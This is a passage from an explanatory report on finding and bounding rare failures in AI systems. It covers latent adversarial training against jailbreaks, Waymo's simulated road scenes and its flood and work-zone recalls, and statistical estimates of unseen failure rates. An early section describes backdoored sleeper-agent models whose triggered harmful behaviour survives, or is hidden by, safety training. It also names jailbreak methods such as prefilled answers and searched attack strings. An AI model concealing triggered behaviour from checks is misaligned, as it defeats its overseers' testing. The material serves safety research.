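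to find the change that makes the harmful answer most likely, and training then pushes the model back towards the refusal. The team perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit. They also perturbed the numbers that represent each word.

The table shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded against a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The perturbation training used none of these attacks.

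| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model keeps rewriting the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A search finds a string of characters that works | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| The same search, combined with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The Llama 3 results don't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing word representations. Sheshadri's team did compare them on the older Llama 2, where perturbing both gave the best robustness on average. On all but one measure, perturbing both also matched or beat a method that trains on attack strings found by search, and it used less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. The training lowered Llama 3's score on a test of general knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the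 researchers could still find prompts by hand that it didn't protect against.

### Triggers that survive adversarial training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues designed a language model to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The team found that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor, as Sheshadri and colleagues describe it. The harmful behaviour also survived other standard safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately, which hid the harmful behaviour without removing it.

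Suppose a car assistant has a backdoor that produces harmful answers whenever the real trigger appears, and also for 5% of prompts that only resemble it. Red teaming finds some of the resembling prompts, and the developers train on them. The model can bring the measured failure rate from 5% to zero just by learning to tell the resembling prompts from the real trigger, but the trigger still works as well as before. The researchers built the backdoor in deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a fault can survive training, not that models develop one by themselves.

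Latent adversarial training doesn't require finding prompts that resemble the trigger. Sheshadri's team reports that adding it made preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, more effective at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Their suggestion that it solves the sleeper-agent problem goes further than the evidence, because the researchers knew that each model had a backdoor and could describe, at least vaguely, the response it produced. For one backdoor, answers to ordinary prompts had an average quality score of 3.08 with latent adversarial training added and 3.56 with preference training alone, both above the original model's 2.64.

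In some of Casper and colleagues' language-model experiments, perturbing activations further entrenched a backdoor, as did perturbing word representations and adding random noise.

### Searching without a list of harms

Sheshadri's method can deal with an unknown trigger, but it needs examples of the harmful behaviour. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid that need by training on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm. The adversary looks for activations that make the model's response contradict the desired trait, and training corrects the response. Earlier versions of latent training used at least 150,000 benign examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. The paper argues that leaving harms out of training should make the model generalize better to them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a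 similar method and suggests that changes to a model's internal representations may last longer than those it learns from altered inputs.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) objects that searching for one harmful target at a time produces a narrow set of cases. Its adversary looks for several changes to the activations at once and records the resulting behaviour shifts in a matrix. The search maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is larger when the shifts are big and point in different directions. Two shifts of size 1 in the same direction give a norm of 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. Maximizing the norm therefore discourages repetition, which is also a problem in automated red teaming. But even a varied set of shifts may not include the one that a real trigger would cause.

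### How far the search reaches

Whether the search can cover a particular fringe input depends on the activations that the input would produce. If training uses the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a fringe input $x'$ is within reach when

$$\min_i \lVert f(x') - f(x_i)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

A snowy stop sign might meet this condition even though its pixels differ greatly from a clean sign's, because a model that reads signs well gives the two similar activations. But if the model mistakes the snowy sign for a speed limit sign, the snow has probably moved the activations a long way, perhaps further than $\varepsilon$. The search also misses a hidden trigger that causes a large change. Perturbing several layers helps because small changes can build up from one layer to the next, and Sheshadri's team found that this usually worked better than perturbing one.

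A saboteur could make the search much harder by encrypting the harmful behaviour, with the factors of RSA-2048 as the key. No simple change to the activations would then trigger it. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such encryption, so this is mainly a worry about deliberate tampering.

Developers have no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$. Recent settings include 6.0 in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), 2.0 in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) and 0.05 in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). The typical size of activations differs between models and layers, so these numbers don't show which search reaches furthest. Sheshadri's team sensibly tried a range of limits and kept those that worked best, but a limit that works for known attacks may be too small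 for an unknown trigger.

A larger limit lets the adversary create activations that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as a potential strength. A model that behaves well for every set of activations the adversary can create will also behave well on every real input, provided the adversary can create every set that real inputs produce. Nobody has yet shown that a limit in practical use meets this condition. Training on impossible activations may also waste some of the model's capacity or make it worse at ordinary tasks. To reduce this risk, Casper's team kept each activation within the range it had taken in the current batch of data. The loss of 2.5 percentage points on Llama 3's knowledge test suggests that the harm to ordinary performance is tolerable at the limits researchers have tried.

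Raising the limit $\varepsilon$ can also make the answer used in training wrong. The method trains the model to give the answer $y$ for every set of activations within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. That works for a request to help build a bomb, where a refusal is right however the user words it. But a stop sign lying on a lorry may produce nearly the same activations as one on a post, and training would then reinforce the mistaken decision to stop. The method also can't teach the sign reader what the temporary sign means, because the sign reader's activations reflect only what it learned from its training data.

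## Generated road scenes for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars make it possible to compare generated fringe inputs with what later happened on the road. Developers test these cars on huge numbers of simulated scenes, and in the United States they must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a new road-scene generator in February 2026. Later that year it recalled its cars over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

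### Why rarity is expensive

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that self-driving cars are hard to make safe mainly because dangerous events are so rare. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. By early 2026, Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average two fatal crashes and have a 14% chance of none at all, so a count of fatal crashes is still weak evidence of whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

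Rarity also interferes with training. A network learns by computing a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its weights, and averaging it over many samples. Let $X_i$ be the gradient from one moment of driving. Suppose a share $\rho$ of moments are dangerous, and the gradients from all the others cancel out on average. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets the ordinary moments to zero:

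$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \qquad\qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{dangerous}} X_i$$

Both have the same expected value, but the ordinary moments add noise to $\mu_1$. If gradients are typically as large in ordinary moments as in dangerous ones, then

$$\text{Var}(\mu_1) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\mu_2)$$

If one moment in a million is dangerous, the usual average has at least a million times the variance and needs about a million times as many samples to be equally precise. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about gradient size to hold best early in training. Once a car drives well in ordinary traffic, those gradients probably shrink, which would reduce the extra variance and the number of extra samples needed.

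Discarding the ordinary moments requires some way of recognizing the dangerous ones. According to Liu and Feng, the car has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, but the quiet minutes before a crash should be left out. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors of danger tend either to be too cautious or to miss critical events. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a predictor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary moments raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real danger. Their method trains the predictor in stages, increasing the share of dangerous moments in the data each time.

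### Training traffic to be dangerous

In a simulator, developers can make dangerous events happen more often. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated road user against the car under test:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; F(\pi_A,\, \pi_E^\theta,\, S_c)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the tested car's way of driving, $\pi_E^\theta$ is the other road user's, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $S_c$ describes how the scene develops. $F$ measures how strongly the other road user affects the tested car's performance. The method also builds in some knowledge of how traffic behaves. Without it, the other road user's best strategy might be to swerve into the tested car from the next lane, and developers would learn nothing from a crash that no driver could have avoided.

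Crashes found in this way can expose a weakness, but counting them doesn't show how often a car would crash on a real road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) instead estimates the probability that, in normal traffic, a safety measure, such as the time left before a collision, falls below a threshold. According to the paper, proving that a car always drives correctly is infeasible because nobody can define "correctly" for every case. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

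In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) create dangerous traffic and still get a usable crash rate. Their simulated cars drive as people do most of the time, but learn when to make an adversarial move and which one to make. The team reports that this greatly reduces the hundreds of millions of test miles otherwise needed, without biasing the result.

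The standard correction for such a test is importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 natural encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cut-ins. It then crashes once in a million encounters, so observing 100 crashes takes 100 million encounters. If the simulator makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, observing 100 crashes takes only 20,000 encounters. Because the simulator made cut-ins 5,000 times too common, each crash is counted as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a crash, which keeps the estimate at one crash per million encounters.

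The adversarial moves have to be sparse because the weights multiply. Suppose each altered decision has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The average weight is 1, but each decision raises the mean square of the combined weight by 1%. The increase is about 5% after five decisions, but after 5,000, which a few dozen cars could make within minutes, the mean square has grown by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{21}$. A handful of runs with enormous weights would then determine the estimate. Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most earlier tests of this kind could handle only short scenes with few vehicles.

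The accuracy of the corrected crash rate depends on the accuracy of the model of natural traffic behind it. If that model gives an event zero probability, any crash the event causes has a weight of zero. A simulator that models only how cars move around each other will never produce a flooded road, however well its traffic is trained to cause crashes.

### From painted snow to world models

Developers first used GANs to change the scene. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) turned footage of sunny highway driving into scenes of snow and heavy rain. Earlier tests had imitated rain by drawing lines over the picture. DeepRoad's GAN learned from 1,000 frames of snow and 1,000 of rain, taken from YouTube videos. The team ran three steering models on the original and altered frames and found thousands of errors, counting one whenever a model's two steering angles differed by more than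 a set margin.

Comparing the two steering angles requires no labels, because a bend in the road is the same in snow. But the test can't detect a car that steers correctly but drives much too fast for the conditions. A car should also behave differently on a flooded road than on a dry one, so a test for unchanged behaviour would pass a car that drove straight into the water.

A world model generates a scene that responds to what the car does. Waymo built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. According to Waymo, most companies train their simulators only on their own road recordings. Genie's broader training is meant to let the Waymo World Model show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, as pretraining can for other generators.

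Engineers can control it in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as a different time of day, different weather or an entirely invented scene. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, palm-lined streets under snow, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

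The model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from video into lidar output. That output may be the least certain part of an unusual scene. Still water reflects a laser very differently from dry tarmac, so a simulated flood is a poor test if the model gets the reflections wrong. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

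Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both kinds of sensor data, and says this gives the most realistic results. This could be the more useful feature for fringe inputs, because engineers don't have to think of an event, such as a flood, that someone else has already filmed.

The Chinese company Baidu presented a similar system, Apollo World, in autumn 2026. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) explains that Baidu wanted one because older simulators replay a recorded drive. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the original car did, the surrounding traffic does not react, and the scene no longer makes sense.

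Baidu also tests on real roads. It says that each new version of its software drives more than 700,000 km with a human safety operator, and carries passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. This should catch a fault that causes trouble every few thousand kilometres. But a car with a hundred times the human rate of fatal crashes would have about a 65% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Counting dangerous situations as well as crashes makes the test stricter, though the test may still miss faults that appear only in a flood or unusual roadworks.

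### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for this defect, which the report describes as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

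The car had therefore recognized the hazard, at least roughly, and responded wrongly. Training on more pictures of floods might have made it more confident in its detection, but it also needed to learn to stop for this water on this road. Choosing the right response may be harder on a 40 mph road, where a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, than in a cul-de-sac, where stopping carries almost no risk. This is only one possible explanation, because Waymo's report gives no reason for the car's decision.

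On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. In May, NHTSA noted in its recall letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the full remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy.

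Keeping cars away from floods requires knowing where the floods will be. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo had to pause service in five southern cities in May after its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. On 18 November it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a storm. That day one of its cars blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. These may not have been the higher-speed roads that the recall concerned, but the incidents suggest that floods were still a problem for the cars seven months later.

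### Closed freeway lanes

The second recall concerned roadworks, which are far more common than floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen entries into closed freeway work zones on three days in April and May. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

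The report gives two causes for the defect. A car may fail to recognize the work zone, or it may give too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The first is a familiar problem, in which a model misreads an unusual scene. The second depends on how two hazards combine, so it can occur even when the car recognizes everything in front of it. A developer who tested cones and other hazards separately might never find the second problem.

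Seven of the thirteen entries also happened in one day. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a closure that causes one car to fail may do the same to every other car that reaches it. A fringe input that is rare across a year of driving can therefore cause a cluster of failures on the night it appears. Risk calculations, however, usually treat rare failures as independent. A large fleet also meets rare scenes more often. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a scene that turns up once in a million trips would turn up about every two weeks.

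Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, unlike after the flood, updated their software. The new version recognizes freeway work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car if it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more help from remote staff. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

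The failures recurred in the autumn, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had limited its cars' driving conditions to reduce their exposure to closures. California barred the cars from its freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled about 4,500 vehicles. It was still working on the remedy in late November. The company said that none of these entries had caused a collision or an injury.

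The June update may still have helped. The reports contain thirteen entries from spring and eleven from autumn, but they don't give the number of closures the cars passed, so the failure rate is unknown. If the fleet passed ten times as many closures in autumn, the update removed most of the problem. The autumn entries show that it didn't remove all of it. Go programs hardened against the ring trick also lost to new versions of it, although the Waymo cars met these closures in ordinary driving, without anyone searching for ones that would fool them.

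The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more cases from the same month. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

The other case led to a separate recall. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision. Officers directing traffic and temporary obstructions are both ordinary, so a list of scenes to generate could easily include each of them but omit an officer who is obstructed halfway through giving directions.

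### What the recalls reveal about the simulator

About two months after Waymo published simulations that included a flooded cul-de-sac, a real car detected a flood and kept driving. A developer can therefore generate a category of scene and have a car that detects it, but the car may still respond incorrectly at some speeds or on some road layouts. "Flooded road" is too broad a category to count as covered, because the correct response also depends on water depth and traffic density.

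These events don't show that the Waymo World Model failed. The reports don't specify which scenes Waymo had simulated, or whether it had used this model at all for the software in the recalled cars. Recalls also give an unfair picture of simulation in general, because they leave out any faults that Waymo found in simulation and fixed before release. The Los Angeles Times reports that, in Waymo's own data over 170 million miles, its cars did 13 times better than human drivers on crashes involving pedestrians. Simulation may have contributed to that result, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

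Even with a good simulator, Waymo could have missed the San Antonio failure in at least three ways. It may never have generated a flood on a fast road. It may have generated one, but the simulated car stopped because the water looked different to its sensors than real water does. Or the simulated car may have driven on, as the real one did, and the scoring treated this as acceptable because the car hit nothing. The remedies would be, respectively, a longer list of scenes, a more realistic generator and a better definition of failure.

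Waymo could find out whether the generator was at fault by rebuilding the San Antonio road in the simulator and running April's software on it. If the simulated car stops, the generator is missing something that mattered on the real road. If the car drives on, the generator was good enough to reveal the fault, and either nobody had generated that scene or nobody had marked the result as wrong.

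## How to estimate what the generated cases missed

When a target model passes every generated test, its developers still need to know how often it will fail in use. They can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a run of correct answers, but the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the sign reader gets a share $p$ of a generator's images wrong. The chance that it reads $n$ independent images without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn$ reaches 3.0, so after a run with no failures the developers can say with 95% confidence that

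$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures on n randomly sampled images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore requires three million images without a failure. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

The images have to be independent random draws from the generator. Three million images made by varying 1,000 scenes count as far fewer draws, and images that a search selected for difficulty aren't random. The labels also have to be correct. A program will probably have to check the three million answers, and it won't count any mistake it shares with the reader.

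### From generated images to the road

Let $Q$ be the distribution of the generator's images and $P$ the distribution of images the cars meet on the road. The rule of three bounds $Q(\text{failure})$, but the company wants to know $P(\text{failure})$. To connect them, divide all possible images into a covered set $C$, where no image is more than $W$ times as common on the road as in the generator's output, and an uncovered set $U$ that holds the rest. Then

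$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure in } U) + \sum_{\substack{x \in C \\ x \text{ fails}}} \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x) \;\le\; P(U) + W\,Q(\text{failure})$$

The inequality replaces each ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ with its largest value, $W$, and assumes that the reader fails on every uncovered image.

If $W$ is 10, the failure rate on generated images is 0.000001, and the uncovered share is 0.0001, then the bound is 0.00011. For a fleet that reads ten million signs, this bound allows 1,100 mistakes, 1,000 of them on images outside the covered set. Testing ten times as many generated images without a failure would lower the bound only to 0.000101.

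The actual failure rate may be much lower. The uncovered images would add only one failure in a million if the reader got 99% of them right. But the developers can't establish the reader's accuracy on those images with a generator that doesn't make them.

They have some choice about which images to count as covered. Suppose snowy stop signs make up 0.00002 of the signs on the road, and the generator produces them at a thousandth of that rate. Counting them as covered raises $W$ to 1,000 and the bound to 0.0011. Counting them as uncovered adds only 0.00002 to $P(U)$ and gives a bound of 0.00013. A generator that can barely produce a rare case may therefore be no more useful for this purpose than one that can't produce it at all.

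At the other extreme, a program that sets pixels at random can produce every image, so $P(U)$ is zero, but $W$ is enormous. Even if $W$ were only a trillion, bounding the failure rate on the road at one in a million would require a failure rate of at most $10^{-18}$ on the generated images. By the rule of three, showing this would take $3 \times 10^{18}$ generated images with no failures.

Both $W$ and $P(U)$ are hard to measure. In theory, an ideal discriminator trained on road images and generated ones would give the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, which equals $D^*(x)/(1-D^*(x))$. In practice, a discriminator gets very few examples of the rare images for which the ratio matters most. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes a coverage metric, defined as the share of real data that falls inside the densest region containing 95% of a generator's output. Locating that region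 requires estimating the density of the generated images from samples, and Borji notes that such estimates need a very large number of samples even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels.

### The chance that the next case is new

Developers can more easily estimate how much a generator has left to show them. The method comes from Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If $f_1$ is the number of sorts seen exactly once in $n$ cases, the Good–Turing estimate is

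$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen sort}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose the sign reader misreads 200 of 100,000 generated images, and the developers sort the failures by cause. Blur causes 90, glare 60, mud 30 and branches 12, and each of the other eight has a cause of its own. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 8 in 200, or 4%. The chance that the next image is a failure with a new cause is about 8 in 100,000.

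The estimate works because each sort contributes almost equally to the total probability of the missing sorts and to the expected value of $f_1/n$. A sort with probability $p$ is still missing after $n$ cases with probability $(1-p)^n$, so on average the missing sorts have a total probability of $\sum p(1-p)^n$. The expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is nearly the same. In simulations with two artificial distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true value.

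Guarantees that hold for any distribution are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one in which, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 100,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.016, 200 times the estimate of 0.00008. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 26 trillion images.

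Software can be tested on huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds such inputs to another program to find bugs, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, mentions a Google system that was producing some 10 trillion a day. He treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, in which each input is an animal and, for example, each path it takes through the program is a species. If no input has exposed an error so far, the next one that does will count as a new species. The chance that the next input is a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out.

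For a long run with no errors, the rule of three often gives a lower figure than Good–Turing, since a fuzzer may have found far more than three species exactly once. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because a researcher can use it to estimate how many more inputs would bring the chance of a discovery down to, say, one in 100 million. Böhme tested the approach on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly little bias, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based partly on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of independent draws.

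Böhme's claims apply only to species within the fuzzer's search space, and the same limit applies to images. If a generator never makes snowy signs, $f_1/n$ will eventually approach zero even though snowy signs still appear on the road. A repetitive generator can even score better than a more varied one, because it runs out of new sorts sooner and its estimate falls faster. In the birthday test, which looks for duplicates in a generator's output, repetition counts against the generator.

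The result also depends on how finely the developers sort the cases. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate what its samplers have not yet drawn, and groups texts by their form. Paraphrases therefore count as separate categories, which raises $f_1$ and makes the estimate cautious. Sorting too coarsely has the opposite effect. If "bad weather" is a single category, the first snowy sign after 500 rainy ones doesn't count as new.

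### Forecasting rare answers from common ones

Counting failures loses information when the target is a language model, because the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each question's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every sampled answer was safe, some questions were more likely than others to produce a harmful one.

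The team found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably with the number of questions. If $Q_p(n)$ is the level that one question in $n$ exceeds, the forecast has the form

$$-\log Q_p(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ come from a line fitted to the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 questions would then be likely to give a harmful answer if a user found the worst question in 100,000 and asked it a few dozen times.

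Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of test sizes. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers saved computation by measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

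A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which questions happen to be in the test. The team also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions, so the forecasts estimate what would happen if it wrote many more questions, and people may ask different ones.

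In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer with importance sampling, the method that corrects crash rates in simulated traffic. They alter the target model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

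The method requires that the altered model be able to give every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues can ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered one. A developer who generates road scenes can't do the same, because nobody has the real distribution of road scenes to mix in.

Their results also show that testing only one wording of a request proves little. They estimated that a Llama 3.1 model had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 28%. The first figure is too small to check against the team's 10,000 direct samples, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

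The team then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. The test was fairly easy, because one language model had written all the rewordings and the random split probably put versions of the same request in both parts.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem with a known answer. They estimated how often three small language models, given random text, would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They first ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often tokens appeared, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect a chosen token to appear even once under ordinary random sampling.

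One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another group, called activation extrapolation, worked without finding such inputs. Its best version splits each sample's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible way, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

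That ranking has not entirely held up. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided the zero estimates but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

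Parulekar and Liu's method moves through the space of activations in stages, each a little closer to producing the token, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. With nine stages and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, the estimate is one in a billion. The method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Activation extrapolation scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A developer who needs a safety limit might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation for the same reason.

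Activation methods could in theory estimate the probability of failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They also suggest testing a model on a distribution that gives some probability to every input it could meet in use. That would remove the uncovered share from the bound above but make $W$ enormous, so it would only help if someone could accurately estimate failure rates like $10^{-18}$.

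Current methods are far from that. Their accuracy has varied even on single tokens from models with at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens. The methods also need an exact description of the input distribution. For more realistic inputs, Wu and Hilton propose using the output of a separate generative model, but the estimate would then again describe $Q$ instead of $P$.

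### An average over generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use generated images to estimate how large a perturbation a classifier can withstand. For a generated image $G(z)$ of class $c$, the score is

$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\Big(f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k \ne c} f_k(G(z)),\, 0\Big)$$

where $f_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$. If the sign reader gives "stop" 90% and its next choice 5%, the score is about 1.07. If it misreads the sign, the score is zero. The GREAT Score is the average over many generated images. Calculating it needs no attacks and no access to the classifier's internals, and on CIFAR-10 it ranked 17 models in much the same order as RobustBench with up to 2,000 times less computation.

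The paper also offers two guarantees. According to its main theorem, the true average score is a certified lower bound on the average size of the smallest perturbation, in $\ell_2$ distance, that changes the classifier's answer. A second theorem gives the number of images needed for the measured average to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{32e\,\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

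Being within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 32,000 images.

Both theorems concern the generator's distribution, which Li, Chen and Ho use as a stand-in for the unknown real one. The theorems don't bound the difference between the two distributions. Li, Chen and Ho also treat the class requested from the generator as the correct label.

As stated, the first theorem also puts no limit on how abruptly the classifier's output can change. A classifier that is completely confident and correct on every generated image scores 1.25, even if a tiny change to each image would reverse its answer. Adversarial examples show that real classifiers can behave this way. The score's agreement with RobustBench supports using it to rank models, but not to certify their robustness.

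Even with a perfect generator, the score would hide failures on rare cases, as average accuracy does. If the sign reader misread every snowy stop sign, its score would fall by about 0.00002, and detecting a drop that small would take about 800 billion images under the second theorem.

### Evidence from outside the generator

To estimate the uncovered share, developers need inputs that didn't come from the generator. The company could draw a random sample of images from its cars' logs and search for the generator's closest match to each, as Bau and colleagues did for church photographs. If the generator can match every image in a sample of 30,000, the rule of three puts the share it can't match below one in 10,000. Even then, the generator might produce some of those images far too rarely, so the company would still need to estimate $W$.

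The company would need three million road images to show that the uncovered share is below one in a million. If those images were correctly labeled, it could test the sign reader on them directly and get the same bound on the reader's failure rate without a generator. Generated images can reduce the road data needed to find failures, but proving that few failures remain still requires road data.

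Incident reports and human testers give less precise evidence, because neither provides a random sample. An incident such as the one on the flooded road in San Antonio shows that a case occurs in use, and developers can check whether their generator produces it. But it doesn't show how common the case is, and failures that nobody noticed never become reports. If human testers find 50 kinds of failure and the generated tests found only 30 of them, the generator missed 40% of what people found. The share of real failures it missed could be higher or lower, since testers don't behave like ordinary users and may overlook the same things as the generator.

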